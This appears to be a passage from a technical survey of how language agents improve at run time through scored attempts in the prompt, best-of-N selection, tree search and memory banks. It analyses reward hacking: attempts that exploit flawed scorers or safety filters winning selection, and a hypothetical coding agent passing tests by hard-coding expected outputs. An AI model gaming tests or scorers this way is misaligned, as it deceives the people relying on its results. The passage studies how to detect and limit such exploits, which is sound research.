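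Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine how much weight it gives to each piece of earlier text, respond to the scores. Song and colleagues assigned random rewards of 1 or 10 to past attempts and measured 2,048 heads. In 597 of them, attention to an attempt varied with its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores therefore affect the model's internal processing, but this result doesn't show that they improve its answers.

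Learning from scored attempts in the prompt also has some theoretical support. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple attention network can imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm on a basic class of decision problems. The proof assumes a special pretraining objective, so it does not show that commercial language models do the same.

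### False and missing scores

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing controls, keeping the attempts in the prompt and changing only the scores. In the flipped condition, the best attempt carried the worst score and vice versa. In the random condition, scores were drawn at random from those that had occurred. Another condition omitted the scores. The baseline was independent sampling with an empty history. The main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and extended versions of the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP.

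True scores and every kind of false score beat independent sampling on all three benchmarks. Random and missing scores improved results nearly as much as true ones. Flipped scores did slightly worse on the programming tasks but stayed well above the baseline. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) discusses a similar puzzle in weight training, where some models improve even under random rewards.

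The experiment could have missed a benefit of several percentage points from true scores. On MBPP+, true scores beat random ones by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.2 to 9.8. On HumanEval+, they beat missing scores by 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 13.0. The results do rule out the possibility that the reward accounts for all of the improvement.

In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues fixed the history so that every condition showed the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, which makes 360 pairs of a model and a problem:

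- In 213 pairs, the history with true scores brought no improvement over independent sampling.
- In 133 pairs, it brought an improvement, but random or flipped scores did at least as well.
- In 14 pairs, true scores beat independent sampling and both kinds of false score.

True scores came first in 14 of the 147 improved pairs. If scores had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would come first in about a third of the pairs by chance, so ties are probably common, and each tie counts against the scores. On many short programming problems, a good score may add nothing. The results were less one-sided when the history could grow over many attempts, and on MBPP+ about half of the improvements depended on true scores.

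### How often the model copies its past attempts

If the scores contribute so little, most of the benefit must come from the attempts themselves. Kwon and colleagues tested whether the model copies them. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten past attempts at a programming problem, generated 500 new solutions for each condition, and counted how many had the same program structure as one of the past attempts, ignoring superficial differences.

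Without any history in the prompt, 16.3% of new solutions matched one of the ten attempts by coincidence. When the prompt included the attempts but not their scores, 34.3% matched one. The next table covers the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts.

| Contents of the prompt | Copies of the lowest-scored attempt | Copies of the highest-scored attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
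| Ten attempts, no scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

A true score makes the model copy the worst attempt less and the best attempt more, and a false score does the reverse. But even when the prompt shows its low score, the model still produces the worst attempt more than three times as often as it would without seeing it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list has a far larger effect than any change of score. The smallest differences deserve little weight, because the paper reports both 1.6% and 2.4% for the best attempt with a flipped score.

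Kwon and colleagues also measured the effect on probabilities. Let M be the set of attempts in the prompt and τ one of them. They compute

Δ = log π(τ | M) − log π(τ | M without τ)

averaged over the tokens of τ. For the lowest-scored attempt, Δ is 0.416 without scores, which means that seeing the attempt makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. Adding a score, true or false, shifts Δ by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. The full swing from a true to a flipped score is twice as large, at about 27%, but still much smaller than the effect of exposure.

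About 30% of solutions matched an old attempt whether or not the prompt told the model to try a meaningfully different direction. Marking all ten old attempts as failures lowered the figure only to about 27%.

The copied material does not have to be correct. Kwon and colleagues spliced together lines from different solutions, and most of the resulting code would not run, but the average score on MBPP was 0.251 with this history, against 0.245 with the intact one. Replacing the history with attempts at a different problem halved the score to 0.122. The model seems to use old attempts as a source of relevant parts and vocabulary more than as a record of what worked.

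### Bandit experiments

Earlier researchers studied the same question with multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, or arms. Each arm has its own unknown chance of giving a reward, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it chose. There is no text to imitate, so the agent has to use the rewards.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five arms, one giving a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Of dozens of prompt designs, only one worked reliably, and it did so with GPT-4. That prompt hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave each arm's average reward instead of a list of past rounds. In more than 60% of runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm early on and never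 returned to it.

These failures occurred even when GPT-4 followed the rewards closely. When it saw the averages but had no hint and no room to reason, it picked the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds, so an unlucky start for the best arm was enough to rule it out for good. With a raw list of rounds, GPT-4 picked the leading arm only 52% of the time. A model can therefore follow scores closely if code has already averaged them.

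*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) treats text classification as a bandit problem, in which the model labels each new text and is told only whether the label was right. Removing or inverting the rewards nearly stopped the learning, which seems to contradict the result from Kwon and colleagues. But the method worked well only when code removed the wrong answers from the prompt. If a filter keeps only the answers with good rewards, inverting the rewards fills the prompt with wrong answers, and a model that merely imitates its examples will get worse. Changing the rewards can therefore greatly affect performance through the filter, even if the model makes little use of the rewards itself.

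Newer models do better on plain bandits. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that when the arms had meaningless names, models explored much like UCB1, a classical algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried. Suggestive names could override the rewards. In a clothing recommendation task with three arms, OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst arm every time when it was labelled "Highest" and the best was labelled "Lowest". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much harder to mislead. Negative rewards led to more exploration than positive ones, even when the differences between the arms were the same, so the models were not treating rewards as abstract quantities.

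Stronger models still have trouble with noisy rewards. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning off, used about three quarters of its measurements to retest options. It lost far more by leaving good options untried than by choosing badly among those it had measured.

### How far the two results conflict

Song et al. and Kwon et al. agree that past attempts in the prompt can beat independent sampling, and that models register the scores. They disagree about what causes the improvement, but their experiments hardly overlap. Song et al. did not test random or flipped scores, and Kwon et al. did not test the Game of 24 or the unseen abstracts. Both papers use ScienceWorld, but under very different conditions. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged below zero with a fixed history, because serious mistakes carry large penalties, while GPT-4.1 mini reached 88 when only its best attempts counted.

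Model size is an obvious but probably incomplete explanation. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. However, GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ problems, and only one of those improvements depended on true scores.

A more promising explanation is that scores matter more when they add to what the model can already see. A capable model can often tell a good program from a bad one by reading it, so a false score next to the code does little harm. In the abstract-writing test, the model cannot tell from an attempt how close it came to the hidden text. The Game of 24 falls in between. GPT-4.1 could work out its own scores again, but having them in the prompt saves that work and shows which step failed. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, supplied one total per attempt.

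Letting the model reason before it answers probably matters too. In the main programming experiments, Qwen-3.5-9B had to return only code. When it first wrote a short thought about the history, copies of the best attempt rose from 3.0% to 5.7% and copies of the worst fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. Some of this shift may come from reasoning that would have found the right answer anyway. The form of the score also mattered. In ScienceWorld, flipping numeric scores did no clear harm, but performance fell when the researchers used words such as "failure" and "success" instead and swapped them. Still, Kwon and colleagues report that instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards did not change their overall finding.

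The most decisive experiment would repeat the abstract-writing test with shuffled scores. Each attempt would carry the score of another attempt in the same prompt, which would preserve the range of scores but remove any information about which attempt was better. The instructions would stay the same, the abstracts would have a fixed length, and the experiment would report the average score per round, not the running maximum. If the model still reached 0.59, the scores would be irrelevant even where they are the only source of information. If it stayed near 0.45, in-context learning from rewards would be real, and the programming results would show only that scores are redundant when the model can judge the work for itself. Testing a small and a large model, with and without reasoning, would show how the result depends on model size and reasoning. The second outcome seems more likely on present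 evidence.

### What follows if the model copies more than it learns

Including a failed attempt in the prompt partly encourages the model to repeat it. Suppose a coding agent once passed its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and an evaluator later caught this and scored the attempt 0. Keeping the attempt in the prompt would still make the same trick more likely next time, so deleting it would be safer than labelling it. Another option is to turn failures into notes. When Reflexion-style notes replaced the raw attempts, only about 12% of new solutions matched an old one, fewer than with no history. In ScienceWorld, the notes worked about as well as raw attempts with true scores.

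It also makes sense to have code select and order the attempts by score. In the programming tasks, showing the model its highest-scored attempts worked better than showing the lowest-scored ones, and good attempts work best at the end of the list. But selection gives the evaluator's mistakes more influence. An attempt that exploits a flaw in the tests gets a top score, so the code places it where the model is most likely to copy it. Without selection, a model that largely ignores its scores is affected little by either wrong scores or more accurate ones. Methods that use the signal to rewrite instructions may also tolerate some errors, but in *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025), such a method performed worse once 60% of the evaluations were flipped.

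Developers can test whether the scores in the prompt affect their agent's results by running it again with the scores shuffled. If the results stay the same, a better evaluator will not help until the scaffold uses the scores in some other way.

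## Sampling many attempts and keeping the best-scored

The agent attempts the same task several times, and a few lines of code return the attempt with the highest score. Unlike putting the score in the prompt, this doesn't depend on the model using it. The agent doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, so all the improvement comes from the selection, and errors in the score directly affect which attempt the code returns.

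### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest version, best-of-N sampling, has three steps:

1. The model produces N attempts from the same context, each without seeing the others.
2. A scorer gives each attempt a number.
3. The scaffold returns the attempt with the highest number.

The scorer may be a program that checks answers, a model judge, or a reward model, which is a language model trained on comparisons between responses so that it outputs a score.

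If a single attempt is right with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. With an exact checker, the agent succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct. Proof checkers are the clearest example because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A wrong proof fails however many the agent submits, so extra attempts never make the result worse. An accepted proof can still answer the wrong question if someone translated the problem badly into formal language. A checker also cannot pick an answer that the model never produces. In the Game of 24 experiment described earlier, 50 independent attempts left about half of the puzzles unsolved.

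Most tasks have no exact checker. A learned scorer, such as a reward model or a model judge, makes mistakes, and the same formula gives the chance that it mistakenly gives at least one attempt a high score.

### Tree search over unfinished attempts

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a hopeless attempt as on a promising one, because it scores attempts only once they are finished. Tree search scores partial solutions and concentrates computation on those that look promising. The root of the tree is the problem, each node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one step.

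*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) applied this idea to reasoning. At each node, the model proposes several next steps and rates the partial solutions, and a standard search algorithm selects which to extend. Breadth-first search keeps the best few at each level, while depth-first search follows one line and backtracks if it looks bad. In the earlier puzzle of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 6, 9 and 13, which can make 24 because 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. Adding 4 and 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model labels each position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search drops the unpromising ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports large gains over simpler prompting on this puzzle, creative writing and small crosswords, but with heavy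 use of computation.

The value estimate now affects every level of the search, so its errors accumulate. Suppose only one branch leads to a solution, and the evaluator wrongly discards it one time in ten at each level. The search keeps that branch through three levels 73% of the time, but through twenty levels only 12% of the time. Long agent tasks therefore need much more accurate estimates than short puzzles. A half-finished program is also often harder to judge than a finished one.

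In Tree of Thoughts, the model rates positions from its own knowledge alone. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, had the agent act first and estimate the value afterwards. One round runs as follows:

1. Selection. The search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level.
2. Expansion. The model samples several actions, and the environment returns an observation for each.
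3. Evaluation. The model reads the observations and scores the new nodes. The scaffold combines this score with a measure of how consistently the model proposes the same action.
4. Simulation. The agent continues from a promising node until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation. The outcome updates the average value of every node on the path.
6. Reflection. After a failure, the model writes a note for later rounds.

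The choice in step 1 goes to the child s of parent p with the highest

V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

where V is the value estimate, N counts visits, and w sets the weight of exploration. Say the search has visited a parent ten times, going eight times to a child with value 0.7 and twice to one with value 0.5. With w = 1, their totals are 1.24 and 1.57, so the search tries the neglected child next. This gives an underrated branch a second chance, which strict pruning does not.

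With GPT-4, the method scored 92.7% on HumanEval, slightly above Reflexion's 91.0%. On WebShop, where Reflexion had shown no improvement, the method raised GPT-3.5's average score to 75.9, which was 22.1 points higher than that of an agent that only alternated reasoning and acting. It also doubled that agent's result on HotPotQA, but the environment there had access to the correct answer, as it did for Reflexion.

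Tree search also has to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues note that in many language tasks this only requires copying the earlier text back into the prompt. That works for a puzzle or a program in a sandbox, but not for an irreversible action such as a real purchase. For such actions, the agent would need a copy of the environment or a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and any errors in those predictions would affect the scores.

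### A scorer that is right 99% of the time

To see how rare scoring errors affect best-of-N, suppose one attempt in 100 exploits the scorer and gets the top score of 1 despite being worth nothing. The scorer rates the other attempts correctly, and their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If any of the N attempts is an exploit, it wins, and the user gets nothing. The chance that none of them is an exploit is 0.99ᴺ, and the best of N uniform values averages N/(N + 1). The expected true value is therefore

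0.99ᴺ × N/(N + 1)

| Attempts | Chance that an exploit wins | Average winning score | Average true value | Average true value if the scorer caught the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The true value peaks at 0.82, with 9 and 10 attempts exactly tied. From 69 attempts on, the user would do better with a single attempt. The user couldn't see this from the winning score, which keeps rising as attempts are added. Testing the scorer on ordinary attempts wouldn't help much either, because it would be 99% accurate on them.

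The same arithmetic applies to systems that filter attempts with a safety model and then return the highest-reward attempt that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives the corresponding case, in which 1% of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The chance of returning one of them is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The paper proves that a more accurate filter does not necessarily prevent this. However rare the wrongly admitted outputs are, the chance of returning one approaches 1 as N grows if they are sufficiently overrepresented among the very highest rewards. The filter's errors do much less harm if safe outputs dominate at the top, but its average accuracy does not show which situation applies.

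### How far selection moves the agent

As N grows, the returned answers become less like the model's ordinary output. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each returned answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that best-of-N returns. The standard expression, with natural logarithms, is

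KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the single-attempt distribution can be derived from ranking alone. Let u be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. For a single attempt, u is uniform. For the best of N, it has density N uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(N uᴺ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000, so each of these tenfold increases in attempts adds only a little over 2.

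This expression is in general an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, best-of-N can at most make the good answer certain, which doubles its probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N attempts, which is a reasonable assumption for long programs but not for multiple-choice questions.

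They also show that the best of N attempts outscores a single fresh attempt at most N/(N + 1) of the time. With ten attempts, the win rate can reach 91%. Another ninety can add only eight points, and in the invented example they reduce the true value by more than half.

### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements of this decline are from 2022 and concern the reward models of that period. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human ratings, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the labels trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then selected by the proxy score and looked at the gold score. For best-of-N, it followed

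R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over a single attempt, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at ten attempts, it would return to zero at about 740.

The researchers chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 attempts, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The formula describes the reward models they tested, not best-of-N in general. The invented scorer above loses its whole gain at 69 attempts. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a larger model produced the responses, selection raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

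Random error alone does not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising as selection raises the proxy score. It rises more slowly than the proxy because selection also favors attempts with lucky noise. The true reward falls only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as in the invented example.

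The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever chose the pairs to compare did not know the rewards. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 attempts per prompt. With M between 600 and 300,000, √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of slowly diminishing returns.

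Taken at face value, the formula implies that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Since K is close to log N, the formula also suggests that the useful number of attempts, N, can grow at most about as fast as the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Past that point, selection among the extra attempts relies on distinctions that the training data never supported.

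### Choosing how hard to select

If the true value peaks at some N, the obvious remedy is to stop sampling there. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of attempts with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how the true value varies with the percentile, and calculates the N at which one more attempt stops helping. In the invented example, that N would be 9 or 10.

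Soft best-of-N, which picks attempt i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ), can also be tuned. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-N. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of them. With about 50 or more attempts, tuned soft best-of-N earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. When a scorer was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

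HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose an attempt is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, the expected true value is 0.11 at N = 1, 0.12 at N = 2, 0.05 at N = 10, 0.24 at N = 100 and 0.01 at N = 1,000. The claim holds for best-of-N if the true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for many scorers, but a developer should plot the calibration data before trusting a single answer.

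Calibration also has to use tasks like those the agent will face. It averages over many prompts, but the safe number of attempts may vary widely between prompts.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection method can do with a flawed scorer. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is ε², the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary attempts. The other is coverage, C, which measures how far the model's own distribution is from that of a better target policy:

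C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y from the target policy π*

A low C is good. If the target policy returns the model's own answers but only the right ones, and a single attempt is right with probability p, then C = 1/p. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most about

C/N + √(N ε²)

The first term shrinks with more attempts, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second term grows, because the scorer is more likely to have overrated the selected answer. In the invented example, ε² is 0.01, so the second term is about 0.3 at N = 10 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 100. With an exact checker, ε² = 0 and only the first term remains.

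Huang and colleagues prove that a large N does cause harm in some cases, so the harm is not just an artifact of a loose bound. Even at the ideal N, best-of-N can fall short by about (C ε²)^(1/3), while the best possible method falls short by √(C ε²). For C = 4 and ε² = 0.01, these shortfalls are 0.34 and 0.20. If the ratio π*(y)/π(y) is limited for every answer and not just on average, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

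Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, score − λ)/β

and samples accordingly. The number λ makes the weights average to 1, and β sets the degree of caution. Since the weight grows only in a straight line with the score, no answer can become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was before selection. The performance guarantee therefore holds for any sufficiently large N.

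When a weak reward model chose among 8,192 Phi-3-Mini answers to each GSM8K question, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-N did slightly better than the new method (+13.1% against +12.4%). The researchers chose the best β for each comparison and acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant. The new method seems more useful for limiting the harm from a poor reward model than for improving results with a good one.

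The invented example shows both the benefit and the drawback of a cap. If the scaffold returns a random attempt from the top tenth of a very large pool, instead of the top attempt, the user gets an honest attempt nine times out of ten. Those honest attempts are worth about 0.95 on average, so the expected value is 0.86, which is higher than the peak of best-of-N and does not fall as the pool grows. But one answer in ten is now an exploit, compared with one in a hundred without selection. Wachi and colleagues prove a general version for safety filters. Limiting how strongly selection can favour any output also limits how much it amplifies the filter's mistakes, but it does not remove the unsafe outputs that passed the filter.

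### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that a cap of this kind is too conservative, because it restrains unusual answers whether or not the reward model misjudges them. They subtract a penalty from each answer's score. To set the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The penalty is large when the network predicts badly, because a bad prediction indicates that the answer is unlike those it trained on. The method leaves the agent's weights fixed but requires training the extra network.

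In one example, the question was how much more laundry one person does than another. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest laid out its steps at length, but it made a mistake in the middle and gave 50 instead of the correct 100. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place.

The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained the extra network only on answers to GSM8K questions.

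| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward model, even though it only favors typical answers and doesn't judge their quality. So at N = 512 this reward model made the results there worse, even when combined with the penalty. The penalty would presumably also hurt results on tasks where the best answer is unusual, which these benchmarks hardly test.

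### Exact and flawed verifiers compared on robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an exact verifier with flawed ones on the same tasks. A model that turns images and instructions into movements controlled a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and the verifier simulated each one and scored its progress and safety. The flawed verifiers either misjudged the positions of objects or simulated an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly.

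Across 60 tasks, 43.8% of runs completed the task safely with one proposal per decision. With 75 proposals, this rose to 49.8% with the exact verifier and 47.0% with the flawed ones. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the exact verifier, but only to 9.1% with the flawed ones. Even a flawed verifier therefore helped a little on average, but in some tasks it did serious harm. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. The researchers picked such cases because they showed the effect, and each had only ten runs.

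A strict rule against unsafe actions did not solve the problem. In a replay of saved decisions that allowed only movements the verifier predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75.

Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the under-responsive simulation, and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the over-responsive one. It helped less when object positions were wrong. The 53.0% and 52.2% results both exceed the 49.8% that the exact verifier achieved with ordinary selection. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but another likely reason is that the exact verifier predicted only five control steps ahead. Progress over five steps is a proxy for finishing the task, so selection can over-optimise it even when it is measured perfectly.

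### The five questions applied to selection

1. Who or what produces the signal? With an exact checker, the number of attempts is mainly a question of cost. With a reward model or a model judge, it is also a question of safety, and a developer has to choose it as carefully as the scorer. In tree search, the agent's own model often supplies the value estimates.

2. Does the signal exist at deployment? Reward models, judges and proof checkers do. Hedging also needs true scores for a calibration sample, which may come from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. Tree search needs a way back to earlier states as well.

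3. What form does it take? Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Soft selection and pessimism also depend on the distances between them, so a scorer that ranks well but exaggerates differences can upset these methods. Tree search needs a value for unfinished work, which few tests or reference answers can supply.

4. Does the signal stay accurate on the outputs that optimisation reaches? This is the weak point of best-of-N, as the invented example shows. A useful test is to have people rate the winners at several values of N, in place of a random sample of attempts. Selection among independent attempts is still milder than optimising code over many steps, where each new attempt builds on the last winner.

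5. Can the agent influence the signal, or does the evaluator share the agent's errors? In best-of-N, no attempt can react to the scores of the others, yet selection finds exploits without any intention on the agent's part. It is enough that the model stumbles on one occasionally. Shared errors are harder to dilute. Under self-grading, a misreading of the task may appear in most of the attempts, and a larger N only finds its most convincing version.

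## Memory carried from one task to the next

A memory bank carries experience to later tasks, usually as text, whereas selecting among samples improves only the current answer. The bank may hold hundreds of entries from many tasks, while Reflexion keeps up to three notes on a single task.

### The memory cycle

Suppose an agent does the back-office work of an online shop through its web pages. Someone asks for the best-selling product of 2022. The agent reads the sales report without setting the dates first, so it names the wrong product. The scaffold then goes through four steps:

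1. Scoring. An evaluator judges the attempt, in this case as a failure.
2. Writing. A model condenses the trajectory into an entry, perhaps "set the date range before reading a sales report". Some systems save the trajectory itself.
3. Retrieving. When a new task comes in, the scaffold searches the bank for related entries. Most systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
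4. Reusing. The scaffold adds the retrieved entries to the context, the agent acts, and the new attempt goes back to step 1.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, write the policy of such an agent as

π(a | s, M) = Σₘ μ(m | s, M) × p(a | s, m)

Here M is the memory bank, μ is the probability of retrieving entry m in situation s, and p is the language model's probability of taking action a after reading that entry. The model's weights affect only p and stay fixed, so the agent can improve only through better entries or better retrieval, both of which depend on the reward signal.

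### Four systems and their rewards

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes the simplest of the four systems. After a task, a model reads the agent's observations and actions and writes a workflow, which is a reusable series of steps for a job such as looking up a customer's latest order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation in which only attempts that the reward marks as successful produce workflows, and the scaffold puts all of these workflows into the context of every later task.

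*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) was designed to help agents learn from failures as well as successes. Each memory entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a passage of advice. A model judge reads the task and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without a reference answer. The system draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, so if the judge mistakes a failure for a success, a faulty approach is stored as a recommendation. The system retrieves entries by similarity to the current task and never deletes any.

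With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 tasks from WebArena, which tests agents on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. When the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its memory entries, the success rate reached 56.3%.

Memento stores cases, each with a situation, the action the agent took and the reward that followed. One version retrieves cases similar to the current situation. Another trains a small network to estimate Q, the reward to expect after retrieving a given case, and picks each case with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where a larger α gives more variety. The language model stays frozen, but the network's weights change, so this version only partly fits the definition of a run-time method. Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that using cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage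 points on tasks unlike those the stored cases came from.

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a single number, the utility, to each memory instead of using a network. The scaffold adjusts this number whenever the agent uses the memory.

| System | Stored entries | Source of the reward | What the reward decides | Trained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows from successful attempts | Model judge | Whether an attempt produces an entry | None |
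| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | Model judge | Whether a lesson becomes advice or a warning | None |
| Memento | Situation, action and reward | Environment | The label on each case and, in one version, which cases to retrieve | In one version, a small retrieval network |
| MemRL | Task, summary of the attempt and utility | Environment | How high each memory ranks in later searches | No network, only one number per memory |

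### How MemRL ranks its memories

MemRL searches in two stages. It first collects memories whose tasks are similar enough to the new one. It then ranks them by

(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × utility

after putting both quantities on a common scale, and adds the top few to the context. Results were best at λ = 0.5. With similarity alone, the agent kept retrieving memories that looked relevant but did not help, and with utility alone, it lost touch with the task.

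After the attempt, the scaffold updates the utility Q of each memory in the context:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward and α sets how fast old results fade. Take α = 0.2 and a memory that starts at 0.5. After a success (r = 1) its utility is 0.6, after a failure (r = 0) it drops to 0.48, and after another success it rises to 0.584. If the tasks stay of the same kind, Q settles around the average reward of attempts that used the memory.

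Q never settles completely. Zhang and colleagues prove that its long-run variance is at most α/(2 − α) times that of a single reward, which is one ninth at α = 0.2. If attempts that use a memory succeed 70% of the time, the standard deviation of its Q can be as high as about 0.15, so two memories with true success rates of 60% and 70% could often swap places in the ranking.

A deeper problem is that Q measures how often the agent succeeds with a memory in its context, not how much the memory contributed. For example, one memory might come up only on easy tasks, which the agent would solve 95% of the time without it, and lower the success rate to 90%. Another might come up on hard tasks and raise the success rate from 20% to 50%. Their utilities would settle near 0.9 and 0.5, so the harmful memory would rank higher whenever both matched a task. Memories in the same context also receive the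 same reward, regardless of which ones mattered, a problem Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They report a correlation of 0.86 between utility and success, but this shows only that utility predicts success.

Nevertheless, over ten rounds on the same tasks, MemRL solved 79.8% of them at least once, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for ten independent attempts without memory. When memory was limited to earlier attempts at the same task, as in Reflexion, it solved 76.1%. So roughly two thirds of the lead over plain retries came from experience with other tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions have little in common, memories from other tasks added nothing.

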